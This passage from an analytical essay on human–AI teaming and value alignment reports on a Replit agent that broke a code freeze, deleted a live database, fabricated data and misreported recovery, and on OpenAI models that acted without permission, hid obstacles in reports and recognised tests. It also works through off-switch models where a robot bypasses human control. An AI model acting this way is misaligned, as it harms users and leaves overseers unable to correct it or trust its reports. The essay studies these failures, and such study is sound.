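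The games are also short, and most show players the result of each round immediately. Anwar and Georgalos's games lasted about five rounds on average, and each began with a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 that had no memory of earlier games. At work, a defection such as a skipped safety check, or an agent's unannounced departure from a task, may go unnoticed for weeks. If two partners work together daily with the payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, and a defector can profit for 30 days before anyone notices, cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance that the relationship will continue for another day is at least 97.7 percent. An agent that keeps no memory between jobs may have no continuing relationship to protect.

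Most of these games give the two sides equal power to hurt each other. Either player in a prisoner's dilemma can punish the other by defecting, and a Diplomacy player can find new allies. But an employee whose company has chosen an AI system may not be able to stop using it, while the company can replace the system whenever it likes. A capable agent may face a customer who can't tell a good offer from a bad one. S++ cooperated with a copy of itself that resisted its bullying, but kept bullying a partner that gave in.

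## Observations of AI agents at work

In experimental games, researchers decide what each outcome is worth and record every move. When an AI agent does real work, nobody sets the payoffs, and most of what outsiders learn about a failure comes from the affected user or the company that built the agent. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent deleted a company's database after the user had told it to stop making changes.

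### A database deleted during a freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people starting software businesses. He was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code from a user's plain-language instructions. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a Spanish university's blog, Lemkin kept both the app and the database on Replit.

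Tom's Hardware reports that by the eighth day, before the deletion, Lemkin was complaining that the agent made unrequested changes, overwrote code, lied and made up data. He had the agent write an apology, which he thought contained lies or half-truths. He still liked working with it, because it was good at discussing ideas and wrote well.

Lemkin described what happened next in a post on 18 July, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces. He wrote that the agent constantly ignored code freezes, periods when nobody may change the program. Even so, he and the agent had rewritten and improved the app's core pages that day. Then the agent deleted the production database, the live one the app depended on.

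SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. He said the agent tried to cover up the deletion with fabricated reports and user data, and told him recovery was impossible.

The database covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. According to Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He acknowledged a problem with the agent making changes during a freeze, but said Replit had backups and users could restore a whole project with one click. According to the article on the university blog, Replit recovered the data. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes the loss as permanent. Recovery is more likely, because that entry dates from the day after Lemkin's post,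 when he may still have believed the data was gone.

Many outlets covered the story, but they drew heavily on Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. Masad's statement is independent evidence of the deletion and the breach of the freeze, but it doesn't establish what the agent was trying to do.

### What may have failed at each step

The same events fit several explanations:

| Event | If common ground failed | If directability failed | If the agent's aim was wrong |
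|---|---|---|---|
| Changes during earlier freezes | The agent took new requests as exceptions to the freeze | The order to stop didn't control what the agent did | It put finishing the app above following the order |
| Deletion of the database | It mistook live data for test data | It could act without waiting for Lemkin's approval | It knew the data was live and deleted it anyway |
| Fabricated reports and data | It thought invented data was acceptable filler | Lemkin couldn't correct problems that the reports hid | It wanted to hide its mistakes |
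| Claim that recovery was impossible | It didn't know about Replit's restore feature | Lemkin didn't use a control that he had | It wanted to stop him from investigating |

Directability failed, since Lemkin gave orders and the agent acted against them. It is less clear whether the agent didn't recognise that the order applied, or did and went ahead anyway. In either case, the platform did not block the action.

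A misunderstanding could explain some of the earlier breaches. If Lemkin asked for new pages while a freeze was in force, the agent had to work out which changes the freeze still ruled out. A human contractor would probably have asked. But no reasonable understanding of a freeze permits deleting live data, so something else must explain the deletion. Perhaps the agent was mistaken about which database it was working on.

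Lemkin could have predicted that the agent would break another freeze, because it had done so repeatedly, but he had less reason to expect it to delete the database.

The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence about why it deleted the database. Lemkin had asked whether it deleted the database without permission during a freeze, so his question already contained most of the answer. A language model can write a plausible confession from a question like that without any reliable information about what caused its earlier action.

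Lemkin was already complaining about made-up data on the eighth day, before the deletion, which also weakens the idea that all the fabrication was a cover-up. The agent may have had a habit of inventing whatever would make the work look complete, much as some agents in CooperBench reported unfinished code as done. Such a habit would harm common ground even if the agent didn't intend to deceive him, because Lemkin relied on its reports to know the state of his project.

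The claim about recovery looks more like ignorance. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. An agent hiding the deletion would also be unlikely to tell Lemkin that his data was gone forever. He seems to have believed the agent, perhaps because he assumed that Replit's agent would know Replit's features. Its confident answer created a mistaken belief, rather than confirming an existing one as silence did in the case of the Vienna talk.

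Rollback can erase common ground too. According to the documentation, it also returns the agent's conversation context to the earlier checkpoint, so a user who had declared a freeze after that checkpoint would presumably have to declare it again.

The agent stopped keeping to some terms of the Basic Compact while Lemkin still believed they applied. This differed from an ordinary unsignalled withdrawal because the agent kept working and answering questions.

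An experiment could distinguish some of these explanations. Replit could restore a copy of the project and conversation to a point just before the deletion, then run the agent many times while changing one condition. If clearly labelling the live database prevented the deletion, the agent had probably lacked that information. If a reminder of the freeze prevented it, the original instruction had probably lost its influence. If the agent still deleted the data with both the label and the reminder, its priorities would be a more likely cause, although it might just be unreliable.

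Geeks Around Globe lists Replit's remedies as separate databases for development and live use, and safer rollback. Like the externally enforced policies that Klein and colleagues described, a separate database protects live data whether the agent misunderstands an order or disregards it, but it doesn't make the agent's reports more accurate.

The case can't show how often agents break a freeze. Lemkin was publicly documenting his project, while users whose agents obey a freeze have little reason to post about it. The case also has no comparison group. Human contractors sometimes delete live data by mistake, so a fair comparison would need to count such mistakes by people and agents with similar access doing similar work.

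### Tests that stopped a release

Developers can avoid part of this problem by giving successive models the same tests. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

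Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that an AI model the company shelved "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI treats both problems as alignment failures, but they are also teamwork failures. Honest reports maintain common ground, and checking back before going further lets the user redirect the work. Tests of teamwork and alignment can therefore measure some of the same behaviour.

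Neither result shows what goal the model was pursuing. GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier OpenAI models at completing difficult tasks without human help. A model that has exactly the user's goal might take unauthorised steps because it finds a way to finish the job, while another might take them because it gives little weight to the user's permission. A test that counts unauthorised steps would give both models the same score.

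Unauthorised steps are a worse problem when agents also leave them out of their reports. If an agent exceeds its authority in 4 percent of tasks and leaves a quarter of those steps out of its reports, one task in 100 includes an unauthorised step that the user doesn't hear about. If both rates double, four in 100 do. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also calls the combination potentially dangerous, and objects that a private company should not decide whether to release such a model.

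In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards. During research, it keeps models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Before and during use by its own staff, it tests the models' alignment and monitors their behaviour. For public release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

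Most of these measures limit what a model can do or help people notice when it does something wrong. Only the alignment tests are meant to show how it tends to behave when it has a choice. OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on those tests alone, which is sensible if a model can pass them and still behave badly at work.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, still left known obstacles out of some of its reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's finding that the model was more likely to do this than GPT-6 Astra, although the two performed similarly on most alignment tests. For example, an agent might say that it had finished a program without mentioning that it couldn't run one of the tests. The user would be in a similar position to a crew whose autopilot compensates for ice without telling them.

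GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. If a model asks permission more often when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how often it asks at work. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning.

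### Agreement reached through repeated use

Some agents are designed to ask before they act. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied one that helps people organise university seminars. The organiser has to find dates that suit several speakers, follow up with those who don't reply, and avoid annoying anyone. The agent keeps track of the replies, proposes a next step and shows which written policy it is following. The organiser approves or changes the plan, then reviews the emails.

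In one example, a speaker asks to give her talk over Zoom. No policy covers this, so the agent asks the organiser what to do. He allows it, and the system saves his decision as a policy for future requests. Organisers can also rehearse with simulated speakers, so no real person receives a badly judged email.

Ten people tried the system with simulated speakers on two consecutive days. On a 7-point scale, their average comfort with letting an AI handle various parts of the planning rose from about 5 before they started to about 6.5 by the end. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to about 6.8. They were much less comfortable with letting it send emails without approval, although that rating also rose, from about 3 to about 4.3.

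The exception was emails asking a speaker to clarify something, which participants became no more comfortable letting the agent send on its own. To write one, the agent has to notice that a reply is ambiguous, decide what information is missing and ask the right question. A policy written in advance is unlikely to cover all of that.

Participants trusted the agent partly because it told them when it was unsure. One described skimming the rest of its output because they knew it would flag a problem instead of doing "something random". This kind of trust is close to what Klein and colleagues wanted when they called for machines to signal their limits, and it differs from trusting an agent because it never makes mistakes.

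The agent can still miss a problem. Long and colleagues used 100 scenarios to test how well it recognised messages that its policies didn't cover. The best version was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a version that worked without examples. Some errors would only cause an unnecessary question, but others would leave the organiser unaware that there was a decision to make.

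Two doctoral students then used the system to organise three real events, inviting 27 speakers in all. They found it useful, but rehearsal hadn't prepared them for everything, and they had to keep adjusting the policies and the tone of the emails. One went back to the simulation because "real life is super complex".

Long and colleagues argue that people often don't know what they want until they see the system act. The organiser in the Zoom example had no relevant preference for the agent to learn until the speaker made her request. Some agreement on goals can therefore develop during joint work and need not exist beforehand. The adaptive robot in the search mission, by contrast, estimated priorities on the assumption that they already existed and would not change.

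This kind of agreement is goal alignment because it covers preferences within one family of tasks. An agent could learn when to remind a professor about an email without learning anything about what the organiser would want in a medical emergency.

The study had no comparison group using a version without the policies or the dashboard, so participants may have become more comfortable through practice alone. All ten used generative AI every day, and their ratings measured their impressions, not how well they organised the seminars. In the real events, the organisers had to approve every action. That is a good way to protect speakers from unwanted emails, but the events did not show what the agent would do if it could send emails without approval.

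Lemkin told an agent to show him its changes before acting, but the agent could act without doing so. DoubleAgents, by contrast, had an approval step built into the software, and the organisers could rehearse without affecting anyone outside. These controls may have made DoubleAgents easier to work with, regardless of what its underlying model would have done without them.

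## Arguments over whether teaming can replace value alignment

Some researchers would use outside arrangements to keep AI in general safe, much as DoubleAgents relied on its approval step. They argue that people have never agreed on values but still live together through rules, negotiation and feedback, and that machines could fit into the same arrangements. Critics reply that these arrangements depend on facts about people that may not be true of machines.

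### Living together without shared values

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case in *Societal and technological progress*. They work at Google DeepMind but write for themselves. They think much alignment research assumes that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing on one ethics. On that assumption, disagreement is a kind of error, and the task is to find the correct values and build them into AI. They prefer to treat disagreement as permanent, partly because many real disputes persist even when people have more education and time to think.

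In their view, conventions and institutions hold a society together. Members of a legislature may disagree about almost everything and still debate, bargain and pass laws if they follow the procedures. People also obey rules for many reasons other than agreement. They may accept a ruling because the court was fair, or follow a rule because they fear punishment, benefit from the arrangement or are used to it. Klein and colleagues' highway drivers are a small-scale example.

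Leibo and colleagues draw four design principles from this:

- Contextual grounding: give an AI system information about where it is working and with whom.
- Community customization: let communities set the norms for the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: have the system keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- Polycentric governance: divide authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

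One example is an off-colour joke, which may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but is unacceptable from a technical support assistant. The same model could run both. If it tells the joke to a support customer, it may only lack information about its setting, and people could mistake this lack of common ground for a bad aim.

This is a good argument against writing one list of values for every setting, but value alignment doesn't require such a list. A machine that learned the norms of each place it worked in, and respected them even when it could get away with ignoring them, would be well on the way to value alignment, because most people would endorse that aim across situations. A machine without such an aim would need something else to make it comply. Leibo and colleagues accept this for people, since a society can function when many of its members only act as if they agree with its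 rules. For AI, they also leave basic safety guardrails to the company that provides the underlying model, so even their decentralised system is not fully open to local choice.

### How law and custom complete a contract

Research on contracts offers another reason to doubt that anyone could write down the right values in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract because both cover only some of the situations that can arise. For example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, earning a reward for each one. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't cover vases.

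A human mover whose contract pays only by the box would still walk around the vase, because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. In effect, law and custom have added a term to her contract. Adding a rule about vases to the robot's reward function would not do the same, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to let machines consult norms outside their reward functions.

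The mover doesn't need to share her employer's values, which supports Leibo and colleagues. But she does need a reason to follow the norm, which depends on her wanting money, future work or a clear conscience. A language model can describe the norm about vases, but that ability doesn't give it anything to lose by breaking a vase.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues more generally that norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate work to other people but do not yet constrain AI systems. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes building such institutions for AI, with boundaries, rules and feedback like those that societies use to govern self-interested people. Under this proposal, people would have to keep correcting the AI system for as long as it runs.

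### Alignment through interaction

Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, apply similar ideas to one user and one agent. They define alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI systems develop, maintain and repair shared understanding, suitable agency and well-judged reliance. Their five questions concern how people express what they want, when an agent should act or ask, how both judge success, what the agent should remember, and how people adjust their expectations. Much of this is joint activity theory in different terms, and they cite Clark and Brennan's work on grounding.

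In one example, a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent uses the personal card that the user has saved on the booking page. It then reports, "Your flight is booked. All set." The agent has completed the task, but the user doesn't know that their own card was charged. The agent treated permission to book as permission to choose how to pay, a mistake it would have avoided by asking first.

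Even if an agent asks first, the user might allow the personal card once and then keep accepting it out of convenience until it becomes the default. Long and Chilton want the agent to reopen such choices, for instance by pointing out that the company account works again. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a broader version of this problem, in which AI systems change the preferences that people use to judge them. Agreement between a user and an agent therefore doesn't show whether the agent adapted to the user or the user adapted to the agent.

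Long and Chilton don't propose to replace value alignment. They call methods that train the model before release "necessary, but increasingly insufficient". Their mechanisms also rely on the agent to some extent. For example, a confirmation step is useful only if the agent can't bypass it or doesn't try to.

### Alignment through membership of a group

Emmett Shear, the founder of Twitch and briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, bases alignment on belonging to a group. His company Softmax published a statement on "organic alignment" in April 2025. According to Softmax's *scaling alignment*, individuals who depend on one another in a group can also adopt the group's flourishing as a goal. Liver cells and muscle cells do different work but both serve the body. Softmax trains agents in simple game-like worlds to learn their roles from each other. It hopes to build up to larger groups and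 eventually include people.

Softmax objects that controlling an AI works best when the AI is weak and control matters least. It argues that a more intelligent subordinate is more likely to be right when it disagrees with the person or rule above it. In an interview published by the investment firm a16z, Shear argued for AI that cares about people and can refuse harmful requests. Leibo's co-author Séb Krier also took part in the interview.

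The statement on organic alignment describes alignment as "a matter of shared fundamental goals", so it does not support replacing shared values with teamwork. On this view, a machine would acquire the right aims by living in a group. An AI that may refuse requests is also harder to direct, so people would depend more on its aims.

The comparison with cells is weaker than it looks, because cells in one body have nearly the same genes and most can't survive outside it. An AI system and its users are not related in that way, so there is less reason to expect their goals to converge. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) instead begins with aligning one system with one person, which it treats as the first and simplest requirement. It expresses doubt that more complicated groups of people and machines will go well if researchers can't meet that requirement.

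### When a machine has reason to let people stop it

If people could always stop or redirect a machine, its aims might matter less. Two related formal models help show when a machine would let people do so.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game for a person and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. If the person wants coffee, the robot aims for the person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. It has to learn what the person wants by observing what they do.

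*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a single decision. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. The person knows which value applies, but the robot doesn't. The table compares a robot that wants only what is good for the person with one that gains 5 from acting in either case.

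| Robot's choice | Robot that shares the person's payoff | Robot that gains 5 from acting |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 | 5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |

A robot that shares the person's payoff does best by waiting, because the person will stop it exactly when acting would be harmful. The robot also has to be uncertain about the action's value. If it were sure the action was worth +10, acting and waiting would both give 10, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

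The other robot does best by acting at once. Even if it understands the person perfectly, knowing that it has a 40 percent chance of being stopped if it waits gives it a reason not to wait, so good common ground doesn't make it directable.

A robot with mixed motives might still wait. Waiting changes the outcome only in the harmful case, where the robot gives up its gain of 5 and the person avoids a loss of 20. So the robot will wait if it values the person's points at more than a quarter of its own. If it gained 50 from acting instead of 5, it would have to value the person's points at more than two and a half times its own. A modest degree of alignment may therefore be enough for small decisions but not for larger ones.

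A machine's willingness to be directed therefore depends on its goals, unless people enforce direction from outside. In this example, a penalty of more than 2 for bypassing the person would be enough if it were certain to be applied. If people caught only half of the attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 4. Rules enforced by physically blocking the robot wouldn't depend on how it valued a penalty, but they would have the same limits as any external policy.

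Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot more uncertain strengthens its reason to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Their game has only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good. With another source, a robot might have reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

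### When the person makes mistakes

The robot's reason to wait also depends on how well the person judges. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, even though the car should serve the toddler's interests.

In the earlier example, suppose the person judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

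6*q* − 8(1 − *q*) = 14*q* − 8.

If the person is right 90 percent of the time, this comes to 4.6. If the person is right less than about 57 percent of the time, the result is negative, and the robot would serve the person better by switching itself off.

A more confident robot has less reason to wait for a person's decision. If it thinks an action has a 95 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 5 percent chance of being worth −20, acting at once is worth 8.5 on average, while waiting for a person who is right nine times in ten is worth 8.45. So a robot with the right goal can have a slight reason to bypass a fairly reliable person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they find the same conflict between the robot's confidence and the person's fallibility.

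*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot a series of orders. It proves that if the person sometimes errs, a robot that works out the person's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows every order. As the robot learns those preferences, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best.

That assumes the robot has a correct model of what people care about. Suppose a cleaning robot's model includes dirt and time but not noise. If its owner tells it to stop because a baby is asleep, it may treat the order as a mistake and keep cleaning. Milli and colleagues found that robots obey too little when their models leave out something people care about, and obey more when their models include irrelevant features. They recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now. This makes sense because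 a robot with a faulty model can't tell whether the mistake is its own or its owner's.

### Delegating some decisions and keeping others

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that a person should delegate all decisions to an AI agent only if their values are almost identical. Delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational even with moderate misalignment, if the agent is sufficiently more knowledgeable or capable than the person.

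Suppose a person would get 30 out of 100 decisions wrong. An agent's goals differ from the person's in ten of the 100, and it always decides those ten against the person. In the other 90, it is wrong 5 percent of the time. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, the person does better by delegating, which leads to an average of 14.5 bad decisions instead of 30.

Now suppose that a bad decision in any of those ten cases causes a loss of 10, and that the person would get three of them wrong. The total loss is 57 if the person decides everything alone, 104.5 if they delegate everything, and 34.5 if they delegate the other 90 and keep the ten, which is the best arrangement. Good teamwork can make up for a difference in values here, but only because the person can tell in advance which decisions to keep. When they can't, they need an agent that recognises those decisions and hands them back.

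### Partners who no longer need each other

Legislators bargain partly because none of them can pass a law alone, and Softmax similarly expects shared goals to grow out of mutual dependence. But a machine may depend less on people as it becomes more capable. If it cooperates only because it needs them, its reason to cooperate will disappear when that need ends, and so will the prospect of future gains that sustains cooperation in repeated games. A machine that cared about the people themselves would still have a reason to cooperate.

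Leibo and colleagues accept that powerful AI systems may seek more power, as people and organisations do. They think the main danger is that one party, or a close coalition, will gain enough power to dominate the rest. They propose spreading authority widely and giving many parties the means to monitor and punish each other. A machine that no longer needs a particular user might still need electricity, computer chips or the cooperation of other machines.

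This is a serious answer if there are many AI systems of similar strength that have reasons to check each other. It is less convincing if the systems cooperate among themselves, which would be easier for copies of the same model. Leibo and colleagues also consider machines that can manipulate or ignore feedback. They call for decentralised feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but they don't explain how to build it. Their proposal makes safety depend less on each machine's goals and more on a balance of power that people would have to maintain as machines improve.

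### Predictable until withdrawal pays

A machine can be a reliable partner for months because it has had no reason to drop out of a task. Suppose half the machines of a certain kind are loyal and the other half drop out whenever that serves their own goals, which happens in one task in 100. After 100 tasks without a dropout, the chance that a user has one of the disloyal machines falls from 50 to 27 percent, and after 300 it is about 5 percent. But if dropping out never serves those goals in ordinary work, the chance stays at 50 percent however long the record is.

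Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield looked for better evidence in the economics of signalling. A degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it much harder to get. Similarly, correction by a person hinders a machine's aims more when they differ more from the person's. A machine's willingness to ask for guidance might therefore show that it is aligned.

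If people judge a machine by how many questions it asks, it could exploit this by asking only when the answer hardly affects its own goals. It might ask about the wording of every email but never ask before moving money. It would then look better than a machine that asked only about the money. People would have to look at which decisions it brought to them.

Supporters of teaming can reply that human partners also leave when it suits them. The Basic Compact allows partners to leave if they disclose it, and an organisation can plan for these departures. The organisation can also require approval for damaging actions and test whether machines drop out when given a reason to. These measures work best against incentives that people can foresee.

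AI agents also change in ways that human colleagues usually don't. Lou, Lu and colleagues note in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) that software updates, new tools or stored memories can change how the same agent behaves from one session to the next. Some of a user's experience may then be with a version of the agent that no longer exists.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that combining several safeguards helps if they fail under different conditions. Suppose an approval step and a monitor each miss one harmful action in ten. If their failures are independent, only one harmful action in 100 gets past both. If both rely on the agent's account of what it is doing, they could miss the same one in ten.

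### Costs to people outside the team

A person and a machine can work together perfectly and still harm someone else. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user and -30 to a neighbour. In the off-switch game, a robot that serves the user proposes the action, waits for permission as it should, and gets it. Similarly, the bargaining agents that misled the other side won better deals for their users.

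In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system serves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also takes into account the system's effects on everyone else. They think better engineering will do more for direct alignment than for social alignment, which usually involves a conflict between an individual's goals and a group's. Society has to settle such conflicts by enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and by making new ones for AI systems.

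A supporter of teaming could fairly say that value alignment with one user has the same defect, since a machine that fully shared a selfish user's values would also harm the neighbour. Giving the machine aims that the neighbour would also endorse would avoid this. But then someone has to decide how much weight each person gets, which brings back the disagreements that Leibo and colleagues describe, such as the one over a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. No set of aims for a machine would satisfy everyone in that dispute, and courts exist partly to deal with such cases.

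Requests that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. For example, navigation apps that each find their driver the fastest route can together fill a quiet street with traffic. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that alignment does not generally carry over from one level of organisation to the next, and that societies should invest now in institutions that can absorb the damage.

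Institutions are therefore necessary on either view, but they often act only after someone has noticed an injury and complained. A machine that gave some weight to the neighbour's interests could hold back before the harm occurred, including in cases that would never reach a court.

### Work that people cannot judge

Directing a machine requires knowing when it has gone wrong. A user who can review only 20 of an agent's 2,000 actions an hour sees 1 percent of them. If the work is beyond the user's expertise, reading all of it may not help. The user could still switch the agent off but would have little idea when to. In the earlier example, this user would be someone whose judgement is right less than 57 percent of the time.

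Voudouris and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and depend on context, and their values conflict. Their attention is limited, they struggle to tell what would have happened otherwise, and they can't reliably verify work that exceeds their expertise. Lou and colleagues add that people and an agent may still share an awareness of the situation after the people have lost any real ability to oversee the agent.

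People already delegate work they can't judge. Most patients can't assess a surgeon's technique, so they rely on licensing, professional standards, second opinions and the threat of a lawsuit. Delegating to AI could work the same way if specialists and other AI systems check the work for the user. Voudouris and colleagues want research on ways to amplify human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI systems do more and harder work.

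Poor human judgement is a problem for current methods of value alignment as well as for teaming. Voudouris and colleagues point out that people select training data, state the preferences that models learn from, and audit the results. If they can't recognise good work, they may train a machine to produce work that only looks good. But if a machine did somehow acquire the right aims, it would keep them even when nobody could check.

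A supervisor's power to intervene may also affect what the machine reveals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an economic model in which an agent puts less effort into gathering information if a well-informed superior is likely to overrule it. They suggest that an AI system that can resist changes to its goals might also have reason to withhold the information people need to overrule it. Directability relies on observability, which would then depend partly on the machine's aims.

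### What shared values leave out

A machine with the right values can still be a poor partner. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples of learning from a person, a person and a robot make two kinds of office supplies. The person first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. If the person ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that began by treating every preference as equally likely would conclude that the person probably liked staples much better, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02 but show that they value the two almost equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

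The robot wants what is best for the person in both cases, but it does better in the second because the person chose an action that the robot would interpret correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' solutions describe the best that the person and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, which assumes much of the common ground that real partners would have to build. The researchers acknowledge that a real system would have to deal with the coordination problems that this assumption removes.

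*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested the idea with people who chose ingredients for a recipe that a robot had to infer. One robot was programmed to assume that people would choose ingredients to inform it. The other used standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people act as if they were working alone. People completed the task more successfully with the first robot and generally preferred it, though many said they had behaved in much the same way with both. Both robots had the goal of helping to make the same recipe, so the advantage came from how the first robot interpreted people's choices.

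Sharing a goal doesn't always make deferring the best policy either. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, changed the off-switch game so that each party knows something the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and both parties receive the same payoff:

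| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

The payoff is 0 if the code is not run. If the assistant always waits, the person's best strategy is to refuse on version 1.0, where modern code would crash the computer, and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 7/4. A perfectly helpful assistant with a perfectly rational user should therefore sometimes act without permission.

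The two could do better by talking. If the assistant said which kind of code it had, the person could run it only when it matched the computer, and the average payoff would be 2. The assistant could then always wait. But Garber and colleagues prove that a limited channel, which lets the parties share only part of what they know, can make a helpful assistant defer less than it would with no communication. So if an assistant runs code without asking, this doesn't by itself show that its aims were wrong. It may have acted on information that the person lacked and that it had no way to share.
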